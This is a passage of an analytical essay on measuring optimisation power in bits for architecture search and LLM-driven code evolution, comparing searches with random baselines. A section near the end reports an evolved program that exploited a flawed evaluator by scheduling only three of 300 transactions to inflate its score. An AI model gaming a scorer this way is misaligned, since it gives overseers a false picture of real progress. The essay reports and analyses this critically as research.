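Defenders of weight sharing can argue that the 2019 studies tested badly trained supernets. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues acknowledge that Bender and colleagues (2018) found a strong correlation between shared-weight and separately trained accuracies, but that result came from a small sample of architectures. Bender and colleagues used a different training scheme, which switches off random paths through the supernet. Li and Talwalkar improved their supernet by training it for longer, enlarging it and limiting the size of its updates. The average error of the selected networks fell from 3.45% to 3.03%, though the new version was also used to evaluate five times as many candidates. The tuning by Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann in 2021 had a larger effect on NAS-Bench-201, but the result was still worse than that of ordinary random search.

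Some later methods also have better records against random search. *NAS-FAS* (2020) uses PC-DARTS, another successor to DARTS, to find networks that detect whether a camera sees a real face or a fake, such as a photograph or mask. PC-DARTS beat random sampling in all four search spaces tested, by amounts that varied widely between them. The paper calculates relative improvement from error rates instead of accuracies, so its figures can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues'.

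Another reply is that the DARTS space is too easy for any search to do much better than chance. Real and colleagues found some indirect evidence that strategy matters more in larger spaces. In their small-scale experiments, which did not include random search, evolution's advantage over reinforcement learning was clearest in the largest of three spaces, which had 19 operations instead of 8 and three times as many combinations per cell. But an easy space limits only the possible gain in accuracy, not the possible score in bits. Even if all designs lie within half a point of accuracy of each other, a search can still find one that only a millionth of them match, provided seed noise doesn't hide the differences.

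More recent papers still use random baselines, but not always the same kind. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) includes ordinary random search, which, as discussed earlier, had very different errors in two spaces. Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues instead compare their 2025 method with a supernet trained on uniformly drawn architectures. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark where the search decides how many layers work at each image resolution, the best run with uniform sampling selected the default human design, which ranks 15th with an accuracy of 90.52%. Their method groups architectures that give similar outputs, then devotes more of the supernet's training to the promising groups. They report that it finds good architectures more efficiently than other approaches when the grouping is good. This supports the case for better-trained supernets, but a uniformly trained supernet is a different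 baseline from random search that trains each design separately.

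## How much of the score comes from the search space?

A researcher can raise a search's score without changing the search, by adding worse architectures to the search space. In the running example, a search trains 50 of 1,024 architectures and returns the 4th best, which scores 8 bits. If the researcher adds 1,047,552 architectures, all worse than the originals, and the search never looks at them, it trains the same 50 architectures and returns the same network. That network is now the 4th best of 1,048,576, so the tail fraction falls to 1/262,144, the score rises to 18 bits, and the speed-up over random search rises from 5.1 to 5,243.

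Tim Tyler, who raised the objection about exhaustive search, made this point by asking for the smallest prime between a million and a billion, and then for the smallest prime between a million and a trillion. The answer to both is 1,000,003. If every whole number in the range counts as an option, that answer scores 29.9 bits in the shorter range and 39.9 in the longer one. In Stuart Armstrong's variant, an agent has to print a whole number and prefers small ones. It prints 0, which scores 33.2 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66.4 if it has room for twenty.

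A commenter in the same discussion thought the problem would go away if we only compared optimisers with each other. That works when the extra designs are worse than both results. A second search that returns the 64th best design scores 4 bits in the small space and 14 in the large one, so it trails the first search by 4 bits in both. But adding 960 designs that rank between the two results increases the gap to 8 bits.

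The number of bits above random search also stays the same after padding, as long as random search draws from the same 1,024 designs as the search under test. Both scores then rise by 10 bits when measured in the larger space, so the lead stays at 1.51 bits. If random search draws from all 1,048,576 designs while the search under test still draws from the 1,024, the lead becomes 11.51 bits.

### One network with several descriptions

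Alex Mennen objects to the C-score because merging equivalent options changes it. This objection applies to tabular benchmarks, where merging can lower or raise the score. If the best network in NAS-Bench-201 has only one entry, merging the 15,625 entries into 6,466 distinct networks lowers its score from 13.9 bits to 12.7. If it has eight entries, merging raises its score from 10.9 bits to 12.7.

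Duplicates arise because a NAS program has to encode architectures before it can sample or alter them. White, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020) define eight encodings in *A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search*. Some number the cell's nodes and record which pairs connect and which operation each node performs. One network can have many codes under these encodings because the numbering is arbitrary. Others list the routes from input to output, such as "input, 1×1 convolution, max pooling, output". These give a network the same code however someone numbers its nodes, but different networks can share a code.

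The number of codes per network varies a lot. Consider cells with four inner nodes, numbered so that data always flows from lower to higher numbers. A chain of four nodes can be numbered in only one way, so it has one code. A cell with the four nodes side by side has 12 codes if two nodes perform 3×3 convolutions, one a 1×1 convolution and one max pooling. A program that draws codes uniformly therefore draws the side-by-side cell 12 times as often as the chain. Finding the best network in the space would score 3.6 bits more if that network were the chain than if it were the side-by-side cell.

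Many programs don't draw codes uniformly either. White and colleagues describe a popular method that picks each operation at random, adds each possible connection with a fixed probability, and starts again if no route leads from input to output. For a seven-node cell with an intended average of nine connections, that probability is 9/21. Each additional connection multiplies a code's probability by 3/4, so a code with four more connections than another comes up about a third as often, a difference of 1.7 bits.

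"A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search" ran random search on NAS-Bench-101 with several encodings, and also with every distinct network equally likely. Other experiments varied the encoding used to alter designs or predict accuracy. With 300 trials per experiment, the paper found that the encoding can affect performance significantly and that no encoding is best for every purpose. It also suggests that the choice of encoding explains part of the success of some earlier algorithms. A paper that claims to beat random search should therefore say how its random search drew designs. To isolate the effect of the search strategy, both methods should use the same generator.

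### The search space as earlier optimisation

A larger baseline isn't always an accounting trick. An engineer who starts with 1,048,576 possible designs and uses experience to discard all but 1,024 may have done most of the work of finding a good one. Dembski and Marks give a formula for this case, which they credit to Léon Brillouin, a pioneer of information theory. Let Ω be the full space, T the target and Ω′ a smaller space that still contains the whole target. A uniform draw's chance of success rises from |T|/|Ω| to |T|/|Ω′|, where the bars mean "number of members". The active information is the logarithm of the ratio:

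log₂ [(|T| ÷ |Ω′|) ÷ (|T| ÷ |Ω|)] = log₂ (|Ω| ÷ |Ω′|)

The size of the target cancels, so shrinking the space by a factor of k adds log₂ k bits. We can use this to split the 18 bits in the example:

| Source | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Restricting 1,048,576 designs to 1,024 | 10.00 |
| Testing 50 of them at random and keeping the best | 6.49 |
| Choosing the 50 with the search strategy | 1.51 |
| Total | 18.00 |

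The split depends on which set of designs we start from. If the engineer had begun with a billion designs, the top row would be about 20 bits and the others would stay the same. The total credit for designing a space is therefore arbitrary, but we can compare two restrictions of the same larger space.

The formula also holds only if the restricted space contains the whole target. If part of the target falls outside, we multiply k by the fraction that remains inside. If the engineer's 1,024 designs had included only one of the larger space's four best, the restriction would have added log₂(1,024 × ¼) = 8 bits of active information. If they had included none, the active information would have been minus infinity.

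An engineer may also be unsure which restriction is right. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) illustrates this with a grid of 16 squares, where finding one target square takes 4 bits. A searcher tosses a coin to decide whether to draw from the rightmost four squares or the bottom twelve. If the target is the bottom right corner, which belongs to both groups, the chance of success is ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1/12 = 1/6, and the searcher gains 1.41 bits from the two restrictions together. If the target is the bottom left corner, the chance falls to 1/24 and the searcher loses 0.59 bits.

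A softer restriction favours some options without excluding the rest. Dembski and Marks calculate that knowing how often each letter occurs in English provides about 0.71 bits per character when searching for an English text. As an invented NAS example, suppose good NAS-Bench-201 cells use 3×3 convolutions on half of their connections and each of the other four options on an eighth. A generator with the same frequencies gains 0.32 bits per connection on average over uniform sampling, or 1.9 bits for a six-connection cell. But it makes a cell without any 3×3 convolutions 4.1 bits harder to find.

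### Comparing spaces by sampling from them

Researchers can test whether a restriction keeps the good designs. In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook trained 500 random networks from each of several spaces for ten passes through the data, and compared the share of each sample below each level of error. They started with a very broad space of image classifiers, whose layers form four groups called stages, and narrowed it step by step to a space they named RegNet. The last column below applies Brillouin's formula to the sizes of their spaces.

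| Space | Number of designs | Bits added if no good design is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting space | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | |
| Two settings made the same in every stage | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 12.5 |
| Later stages at least as wide and as deep as earlier ones | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 9.2 |
| RegNet, where widths follow a simple linear rule | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 10.8 |

The formula would give the whole process 32.5 bits, including 12.5 for sharing the two settings. But sharing them left the distribution of errors almost unchanged, so this step must have removed good and bad designs at about the same rate. It made the space simpler but contributed close to zero bits. Requiring later stages to be wider and deeper did improve the distribution.

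The samples give a better measure of what a restriction adds. This is the share of good designs after the restriction divided by the share before it, expressed as a base-2 logarithm. If the share of designs below some error level rises from 5% to 20%, the restriction has added 2 bits at that level. But 500 networks per space are too few to learn much about designs rarer than about one in 170, which are the ones a good search looks for.

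The group's earlier paper, *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019), compared the cell spaces of five NAS papers in this way. The newer spaces were generally better than the earliest ones, and the DARTS space was the best overall. Some of the progress that papers credited to new search strategies may therefore have come from new spaces.

Regret can also be split between the space and the strategy. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, defines a system's reachable region as the candidates it has some chance of visiting within its budget. The gap between its result and the best candidate anywhere is then the sum of two gaps:

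total gap = (gap between the result and the best reachable candidate) + (gap between the best reachable candidate and the best of all)

In NAS, a program may find the best architecture in its space and still leave a large gap to the best architecture outside it. Shu tested this idea on 270 artificial problems with 101 candidates each. In most of them, the starting region did not contain the best area. Local search confined to that region had an average gap of 3.19, hardly better than the 3.21 of random draws from the same region. Random draws from the full space had an average gap of 0.15.

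This is a single-author preprint, and Shu built the problems to show the effect. Each run had 45 evaluations, enough for random draws to find the best of 101 candidates more than a third of the time. In a realistic architecture space, searching beyond the starting region would include far more bad designs, so the comparison could easily have the opposite result.

### No free lunch

An engineer can restrict a space usefully only by knowing something about which designs work. A search strategy depends on such knowledge too. The best-known theorems about search without it are the no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) summarises the general result that every search method does as well as uniform random sampling when averaged over a set of problems that is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation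 if, for each table of accuracies it contains, it also contains every table that assigns the same accuracies to the designs in a different order.

Suppose three designs have accuracies of 90%, 93% and 94%, which can be assigned to them in six equally likely ways. A search that tests two different designs finds the best one in four of the six cases, whichever two it picks. The first design's accuracy can't help the search choose the second, because the remaining two accuracies are equally likely to belong to either untested design.

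In real architecture spaces, similar designs tend to have similar accuracies. That is why local search did far better on NAS-Bench-201's real accuracies than on random numbers.

Montañez wanted a bound on how many problems can suit an algorithm, not just on its average performance. A problem here consists of a target set of k designs and an information resource, which is any string of bits the search can consult, such as a table of accuracies. The count includes every possible pairing of the two, so in most pairings the resource contains nothing useful about the target. Let p be the chance that one uniform draw hits the target, and q the average chance that one of the algorithm's queries does. Then

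share of problems with q ≥ q_min ≤ p ÷ q_min

This is because q averages exactly p over all the pairings. If q were at least q_min on more than a fraction p/q_min of the problems, those problems alone would push the average above p. In bits, an algorithm can have b or more bits of active information per query on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of problems. For example, if each target is four designs out of 1,024, an algorithm can have a 50% hit rate per query on at most one problem in 128.

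According to Montañez, the result answers critics who say that real problems don't follow a uniform distribution, because favourable problems are rare whatever the distribution. But this is a statement about how many there are. Real problems could still come mostly from the favourable few, and Montañez accepts that they must if an algorithm is to do well on average. Another theorem in the paper limits the hit rate by what the resource reveals:

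q ≤ (I(T;F) + D + 1) ÷ I_Ω

I(T;F) is the number of bits that the resource F reveals about the target T, D measures how predictable the target is beforehand, the 1 allows for luck, and I_Ω is −log₂ p. If the target is the single best of 1,024 designs, all equally likely to be the target, and the resource reveals 4 bits, then q can be at most (4 + 0 + 1)/10 = 50%. A complete table of accuracies reveals all 10 bits, so the theorem would set no limit on q, but in NAS each entry in the table takes a training run.

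Montañez also applies the bound to a search that has already tested some designs. After 50 trainings, 974 designs remain. The next query can have at least a 50% chance of success in at most 0.8% of the possible ways to place four good designs among them. To do better, the search has to rely on the assumption that results from tested designs help predict results from untested ones. White and colleagues' results on NAS-Bench-201 suggest that this assumption is sound for small image classifiers.

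### The search for a search

*The Search for a Search* contains two further theorems. The "horizontal" one divides the space into separate targets and averages a search's active information over them, weighting each by its baseline probability. This average is never positive. Suppose a search puts 75% of its probability on one half of a space and 25% on the other. Its active information is 0.58 bits if the target is the favoured half and −1 bit if the target is the other half, for an average of −0.21. But its average hit rate is still 50%, the same as for a uniform draw. The average active information is negative because it averages logarithms, not because the search hits the target less often.

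The "vertical" theorem concerns the difficulty of finding a good search by chance. Dembski and Marks represent a search by the probabilities with which it returns each design, then draw those probabilities uniformly from all the possible combinations. For a single target among K designs, the chance of drawing a search with a hit rate of at least q is (1 − q)^(K − 1). With 1,024 designs, this gives:

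| Required hit rate | Active information | Bits needed to find such a search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/128 | 3 bits | 11.6 |
| 1/16 | 6 bits | 95 |
| 1/2 | 9 bits | 1,023 |

Finding the target directly takes only 10 bits, so by this calculation, finding a good search is harder than finding the design itself. The difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially with the active information required. Montañez proves a weaker bound for the same situation, under which finding a search with b bits of active information takes at least b bits.

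The numbers are large because of the baseline. A combination of probabilities drawn in this way usually spreads its weight over all 1,024 designs without a meaningful pattern. Researchers developing a NAS method start instead with strategies that favour accurate designs, and such strategies are a tiny part of the set of possible combinations.

### The argument over intelligent design

Dembski and Marks use this work to argue for intelligent design. They reason that if a successful search needs active information, evolution must have got its information from somewhere. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)*, Felsenstein (2009) quotes Dembski's claim that the work points beyond evolution and "thus, indirectly, to a designer".

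The evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein at first objected that Dembski and Marks were averaging over all possible fitness surfaces, most of which look nothing like real ones. (A fitness surface assigns a fitness to every genotype, as a benchmark table assigns an accuracy to every architecture.) In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, he and English withdraw that description. A later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert averages over "searches", meaning distributions of results, which Felsenstein and English consider even less realistic. Most of those searches do not use fitness, and some search for bad genotypes.

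Their counterexample is a simulated organism with 1,000 DNA bases. At each step it examines all 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one base and moves to the fittest if that is an improvement. After one step from a random start, it is about 3,001 times as likely to have reached the best sequence as a single uniform draw. English also ran it on "white noise" surfaces, where each sequence's fitness is random and unrelated to that of any other. It typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of the others.

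Selection beats a single random draw in these results, but the organism examines thousands of sequences. Random search with 3,001 draws would also be 3,001 times as likely as a single draw to hit the target, and the best of 5,000 draws typically beats about 99.98% of the space. On white noise, the organism therefore does about as well as random search with a similar number of evaluations, as expected from the no free lunch theorems.

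Smooth surfaces make a much larger difference. In the most favourable case that Felsenstein and English consider, the surface has no local peaks, and the organism reaches the best sequence from any of 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points within 49 steps. This amounts to 356 bits of active information relative to one draw. Random search would gain 17 of those bits with the same number of evaluations, roughly 147,000, which leaves about 339 for the combination of a smooth surface and a strategy that exploits it. Felsenstein and English argue that ordinary physics makes real surfaces much smoother than white noise, because distant parts of a system usually interact only weakly, so changing one base rarely does as much damage as changing all of them.

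In a reply quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), Ewert grants that weak long-range interactions should make a landscape "somewhat smoother" and so supply some active information. The blog's contributors took this as a decisive concession. The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) accepts that Felsenstein and English never disputed the theorems, but says they did dispute whether active information in a fitness surface requires a designer to have put it there. They leave the question of who or what set the laws of physics to cosmologists.

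I think the critics are right about what follows from the theorems. Active information measures how well a search suits a target, whatever the reason, so we can't tell from a positive value where the match came from. In NAS, we know that engineers designed the search space, but we don't know how much of the match they supplied through the space and how much through the strategy. A method can also match one dataset and not another, as CNAS did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

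### A baseline without the optimiser

In *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Alex Altair could not find a general way to specify what would have happened without the optimiser. Removing the optimiser could mean that its matter is gone or that it is present but does nothing. One commenter suggested replacing its output with random noise to separate the quality of its decisions from its physical power. A paralysed person would then not score lower just for being unable to raise an arm. Altair replied that random output can be much worse than no output, since a car with random controls crashes while an idle car stays still.

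For NAS, random output means a randomly drawn design, and doing nothing means keeping the network an engineer already has. Comparing a search with these two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. In Dong and Yang's experiments on CIFAR-10, regularised evolution beat random search but on average did slightly worse than ResNet. A single existing network is also unsuitable as a baseline for measuring optimisation power in bits. A baseline that always returns ResNet has no chance of matching a more accurate design, so any such design scores infinity and every other design scores zero.

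Abram Demski (2023) says in *Meaning & Agency* that to set any baseline, we have to forget the agent whose optimisation we want to measure while keeping the rest of our knowledge fixed. Otherwise, someone who knows a search's code and random seed could predict its result exactly, and with that prediction as the baseline, every result would score 0 bits. Demski thinks it is often, but not always, clear how to forget an agent, and suspects that a general procedure would need some way of detecting agents. We would then have to find an agent before we could use the comparison to check it.

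A search strategy's contribution is fairly easy to isolate, because the strategy is usually a separate part of the program. We can replace its choices with random draws and keep the search space, the encoding, the training recipe and the budget the same. To measure the engineers' contribution as well, we would need a baseline that excludes what they knew when they built the space but keeps the other facts about neural networks. It is much less clear which designs that baseline would include, or how probable each one would be.

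## Does the measure work for searches over programs and for language models that propose designs?

Programs are a harder test for the measure than architectures, because there are far more of them and almost none do anything useful. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how rare the useful ones are. The system evolves complete learning algorithms from elementary mathematical operations. In most architecture searches, a standard algorithm trains every candidate, but AutoML-Zero must find the training algorithm too.

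### Evolving learning algorithms from scratch

Each candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program with three parts. Setup can store starting values, Predict computes an output for one example, and Learn adjusts the stored values using the correct answer. The 65 available operations are at roughly high-school level, such as adding two numbers or taking a sine, and include no derivatives or machine-learning concepts. To evaluate a program, the system runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on validation examples.

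The search uses regularised evolution, as the earlier architecture searches did. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one argument of an instruction, or fills a whole part with random instructions.

To find out how difficult this space is to search, Real and colleagues started with very simple tasks. In linear regression, for example, a program receives eight numbers and has to predict a ninth, which is a fixed weighted sum of them. They ran random search for a long time and counted the programs that had a lower average error than a hand-designed linear model trained by gradient descent. About one in 10⁷ qualified, so they define the task's difficulty as 10⁷.

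They then ran evolution many times, with 10,000 programs per run, until the runs together had tested as many programs as random search. Evolution found acceptable programs five times as often. This probably understates its advantage, because they counted at most one success per run in case a run had copied the same good program many times.

The AutoML-Zero experiments compared evolution with random search on four types of task, and evolution's advantage grew as acceptable programs became rarer. Real and Liang (2020) say in the blog post *AutoML-Zero* that accurate algorithms can be as rare as one in 10¹² and that evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search. On nonlinear data, random search found no solutions, but evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and wrote code for backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change.

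### AutoML-Zero's frequencies in bits

The negative logarithm of each frequency is the optimisation power of a program that just meets the standard. The logarithm of evolution's speed-up is its lead over random search for the same target.

| | Frequency under random search | Optimisation power | Evolution's speed-up | Evolution's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 1 in 10⁷ | 23.3 bits | 5 | 2.3 bits |
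| Rarest reported | 1 in 10¹² | 39.9 bits | 10,000 to 100,000 | 13.3 to 16.6 bits |

This is close to a direct application of the measure. The baseline distribution is explicit (every instruction is random), and the researchers fixed the standard in advance. They were able to estimate the tail fraction by plain sampling because the programs are tiny. In its main experiments, AutoML-Zero tested up to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core. At that rate, testing 10¹² programs would take about three years on one core, or about a day on a thousand.

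Evolution had five successes per 10⁷ programs on linear regression, so a single run of 10,000 programs had a 0.5% chance of solving it, compared with 0.1% for random search. Relative to a single random draw, the evolution run has 15.6 bits of active information, but 13.3 of those come from testing 10,000 programs rather than one.

If the blog post's two figures belong to the same task, evolution needed about 2 million programs per success on linear regression and between 10 million and 100 million on the hardest task. Acceptable programs were 100,000 times rarer on the hardest task, but evolution needed only 5 to 50 times as many programs per success, so no single speed-up describes evolution, as with local search on LeadingOnes.

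The scores also depend on how much help the researchers gave. For these small tasks, they allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed each part at its length in that solution, because random search would otherwise have found nothing. In one task, the Learn part could use five operations, compared with 58 in the main experiments. If a solution required four particular operations, choosing from 58 instead of 5 would make the solution 11.6⁴, or about 18,000, times rarer, which adds 14.1 bits. The 23.3 bits for linear regression therefore measure the search only within a space that researchers had already used a lot of human knowledge to narrow.

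Later experiments in the paper measured hit rates directly, counting a run as a hit if it beat a plain neural network on small image tasks. Each version of the system had 30 runs of equal length. The basic version never succeeded. A version that recognised programs with identical behaviour and reused their scores succeeded in 13% of its runs. Adding a second dataset and stopping poor programs early raised this to 53%, a gain of 2.0 bits of active information. Reusing scores and stopping early mainly avoid wasted computation, so a comparison at an equal number of full evaluations would have missed part of their benefit.

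### When a language model writes the candidates

In newer systems, a language model proposes the changes, replacing random mutation. EvoPrompting (2023), an early example, used a language model to write code for neural architectures, and ASI-Arch (2025) did the same more autonomously. FunSearch used this method to find new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, extended it to algorithms and to the low-level programs that run on AI chips. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

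Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested OpenEvolve and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve. One of their tasks was the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A run works like this:

1. The system writes a prompt containing the current program and some earlier programs from an archive.
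2. The language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, writes a changed version of the program.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores its output.
4. The system adds the program to the archive and chooses which program to develop next, favouring good ones.

Each run makes 200 proposals. The researchers did 40 independent runs, or 8,000 proposals, for each combination of system and task. With three systems and five tasks, that made 600 runs in total. On the Heilbronn problem, the best score from each EvoX run averaged 0.0296. The best score across all 40 runs was 0.0352, which is 19% higher.

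For comparison, they ran a random search with the same language model as the generator, sampling 8,000 programs per task. Each prompt contained only the task description, so no program could build on an earlier one.

### Which distribution counts as chance?

Another of the five tasks, Cloudcast, is to write a program that plans how to broadcast data over a network cheaply. Of the 8,000 independent samples, 4,898 ran and received a score. A search that returned a program only as good as the worst of these would score 0.71 bits, because about 61% of the samples are at least as good.

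The baseline could instead be random strings. There are 95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁶⁵⁷⁰, strings of 1,000 characters drawn from the 95 printable ones on a keyboard. Even if 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them were working Cloudcast programs, each would score at least 4,570 bits. The same program therefore scores either less than 1 bit or several thousand, depending on the baseline. Almost all of the difference comes from the language model's ability to write working code, which it had before the search began.

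Independent samples from the same model are the right baseline for measuring what the loop adds, because the loop and the baseline then use the same model, task description and evaluator. This baseline doesn't suit comparisons between two language models, because a stronger model is more likely to produce good programs, so the same program scores fewer bits when the stronger model finds it.

The model's own samples also describe the search space more usefully than a list of all possible programs. A language model usually gives some tiny probability to almost any string, so nearly every program is formally reachable. Shu therefore counts a candidate as effectively reachable only if the search has at least some chosen probability α of visiting it within its budget.

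AutoML-Zero's best evolved algorithm reached 84.06% accuracy on a set of two-class image tasks, while a hand-designed two-layer network, tuned with the same total compute, reached 82.22%. This is a useful improvement, but it doesn't give us a measurement in bits because, as with ResNet earlier, a single human design can't serve as the baseline. For that, we would need to know how often engineers with a given amount of time produce a design at least as good.

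### Equal proposals or equal tokens

Papers on these systems usually compare them at an equal number of proposals. Oved and colleagues show that this favours evolution, because its prompts contain earlier programs and tend to get longer during a run. They counted the tokens, or short pieces of text, that the language model read and wrote. An independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens on average, depending on the task. A proposal used about 23,000 with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve.

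With equal tokens, sampling therefore gets between 4.6 and 7.2 times as many attempts as evolution, depending on the task. Random search gains about 1 bit each time the number of attempts doubles, so comparing at equal tokens instead of equal proposals reduces evolution's lead by 2.2 to 2.8 bits. The three systems also use different amounts of compute per proposal. On one task, an equal number of proposals gave one system 1.9 times as much compute as another, an advantage equivalent to nearly 1 bit of random sampling.

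The scores themselves appear to change only modestly when the comparison is made at equal tokens instead of equal proposals. EvoX's lead on the Heilbronn problem falls from 33% to 28%, and OpenEvolve's lead on Cloudcast goes from 2% to −1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. At equal tokens, evolution leads by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Repeating the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same split between them.

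Measured in bits, evolution may still have a substantial advantage over sampling at equal cost, although Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage largely vanishes. They report how much sampling's best score rose when the number of samples last doubled, from which we can estimate how many more doublings sampling would need to catch up with EvoX. Each of those doublings counts as about 1 bit above random search for EvoX.

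| Task | EvoX's lead at equal tokens | Sampling's gain from its last doubling | Doublings needed to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heilbronn | 28% | 1.37% | 18 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4% | 0.44% | 9 |
| Cloudcast | 5% | 3.63% | 1.4 |
| PRISM | 0% | 0.38% | about 0 |
| Circle packing | 4% | 0.00% | no estimate |

A 4% lead on transaction scheduling could amount to six times as many bits as a 5% lead on Cloudcast. On circle packing, which means fitting circles into a square, sampling had stopped finding better results, so even a huge number of further samples might never match evolution.

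These are rough extrapolations. They assume that each further doubling adds the same percentage. If gains shrink, as they usually do, evolution's true lead would be larger. But the gain from the last doubling depends on a few exceptionally good samples, and a lucky sample of a new kind could close the gap much sooner. The comparison also stops after 8,000 samples, when evolution has used only about a fifth of its logged proposals and is still improving.

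Nine bits of optimisation power may not matter to someone who needs a good scheduler if they raise its score by only 4%, but they should matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the loop does anything that sampling can't do with little compute.

Researchers also have to decide how to split the budget between runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of runs and their length. On Cloudcast, EvoX had the lowest average score of the three systems in a single run, but the highest when the researchers kept the best of 40 runs. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A score in bits would therefore describe a system together with its way of dividing the budget. If the score came from the best of 40 runs, the sampling baseline would need the combined budget of all 40.

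### Programs that exploit the scorer

The largest apparent success in these experiments came from an error in the evaluator. In transaction scheduling, a program has to order 300 transactions, divided into three batches, so that they finish quickly. AdaEvolve's best program scored about five times as high as the best independent sample, but it scheduled only one transaction from each batch and dropped the other 297. The evaluator checked that the schedule didn't repeat any transactions, but not that it included all of them.

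When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and credited only those that scheduled every transaction, AdaEvolve's lead fell from 406% to 2%. Comparing methods at equal token use had not by itself reduced the lead, because the search found the exploit early.

Optimisation power can't distinguish such a program from a real improvement. It depends on how rare the result is under the scoring rule, and under this rule the three-transaction schedule scored higher than all the legitimate ones. Correcting the evaluator changes the ranking of the programs, so both the search's result and the samples need new scores. Exploits also become more likely when a search runs longer or is repeated more times. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this exploit, so a researcher who made a single run would probably have missed it.

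### Other tests against simple methods

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion across several domains. It argues that researchers often change other things along with the search method, such as the domain knowledge supplied to it, and then credit the search with the whole gain. NAS researchers found the same problem when they compared methods from different search spaces.

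*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) also gives evidence for evolution, from a search for programs that control how a mobile network shares its capacity. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, it compared prompting alone with three forms of evolution, running each method ten times with 64 proposals per run. Each evolutionary run generated 16 initial programs, then made four changes in each of 12 rounds. All three forms of evolution kept improving as they made more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after its first proposals.

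That comparison gave both methods the same number of proposals. If each proposal cost six times as much as an independent sample, as it did on average in the IBM experiments by Oved and colleagues, prompting alone should have had nearly 400 samples for the same cost. But prompting alone had almost stopped improving well before 64 samples, so the extra ones might not have helped much. Its curve resembles the one for circle packing, where a small lead may represent many bits.

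*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines these systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. On mathematical tasks, the researchers could often match or beat a run's final result by taking one program from the middle of the run and tuning its numerical settings with Bayesian optimisation. Part of the apparent search over programs is therefore a search over numbers. A study could measure the part that needs a language model by applying the same tuning to the best independent samples.

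A stronger baseline uses some feedback by repeatedly sampling edits to the best verified program so far, but it keeps no archive. Oved and colleagues cite work by Beck, Ogren and Kobren that does this. Comparing evolution with this baseline would measure what the archive and selection rules add, whereas comparing it with independent samples measures the value of the whole loop. A system's lead in bits will usually be smaller against the stronger baseline.

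The number of proposals may become even less useful as the systems change. According to *TurboEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve produces one new program per iteration. TurboEvolve prompts the model for several different programs in one response, so that a long prompt doesn't have to be processed separately for each one. Programs from the same response aren't independent, and counting each one as a full proposal would overstate the compute used.

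### Designs the model may have seen in training

A language model may propose a good design because that design was in its training data. AutoML-Zero's random mutations could not copy backpropagation from existing text, although its engineers supplied suitable operations. A language model was almost certainly trained on many explanations of backpropagation, so it would be much less surprising if it produced the same code.

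Achille and Soatto start from a classic result about a universal solver, a program that can tackle any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If a specialised solver A takes time T to find a solution, the universal solver takes at most 2^ℓ × T, where ℓ is the length of A's description in bits. Past data can shorten that description, and each bit removed halves the bound. A method that takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch might take only 20 if the data already contain it, because the description only has to give its location.

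Using independent samples as the baseline partly corrects for this. If one sample in four reproduces a published design, a search that returns that design scores only 2 bits. With random code as the baseline, the same search would score thousands of bits, though most of the credit would belong to the people who invented the design.

The correction is incomplete because a loop can lead the model to recall a design that it rarely recalls from the task description alone. Suppose only one independent sample in a million reproduces the design, but an intermediate program resembles the design closely enough for the model to recall the rest. The loop then scores about 20 bits for retrieving the design. This is an advantage over sampling, but it doesn't show that the loop can find something new. To test that, researchers could use problems written after the model's training data ended, or change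 a known problem so that its published solutions no longer work.

### Speed-up on a fixed task

AI companies tend to publish simpler measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude, the company's AI model, receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

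The test shows a large improvement between models on the same task with the same starting code. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the 52, because the possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and says it isn't a speed-up of real training. If the starting code had already been twice as fast and both models still reached the same final programs, the figures would be about 1.5 and 26, but the ratio between them would still be about 17.

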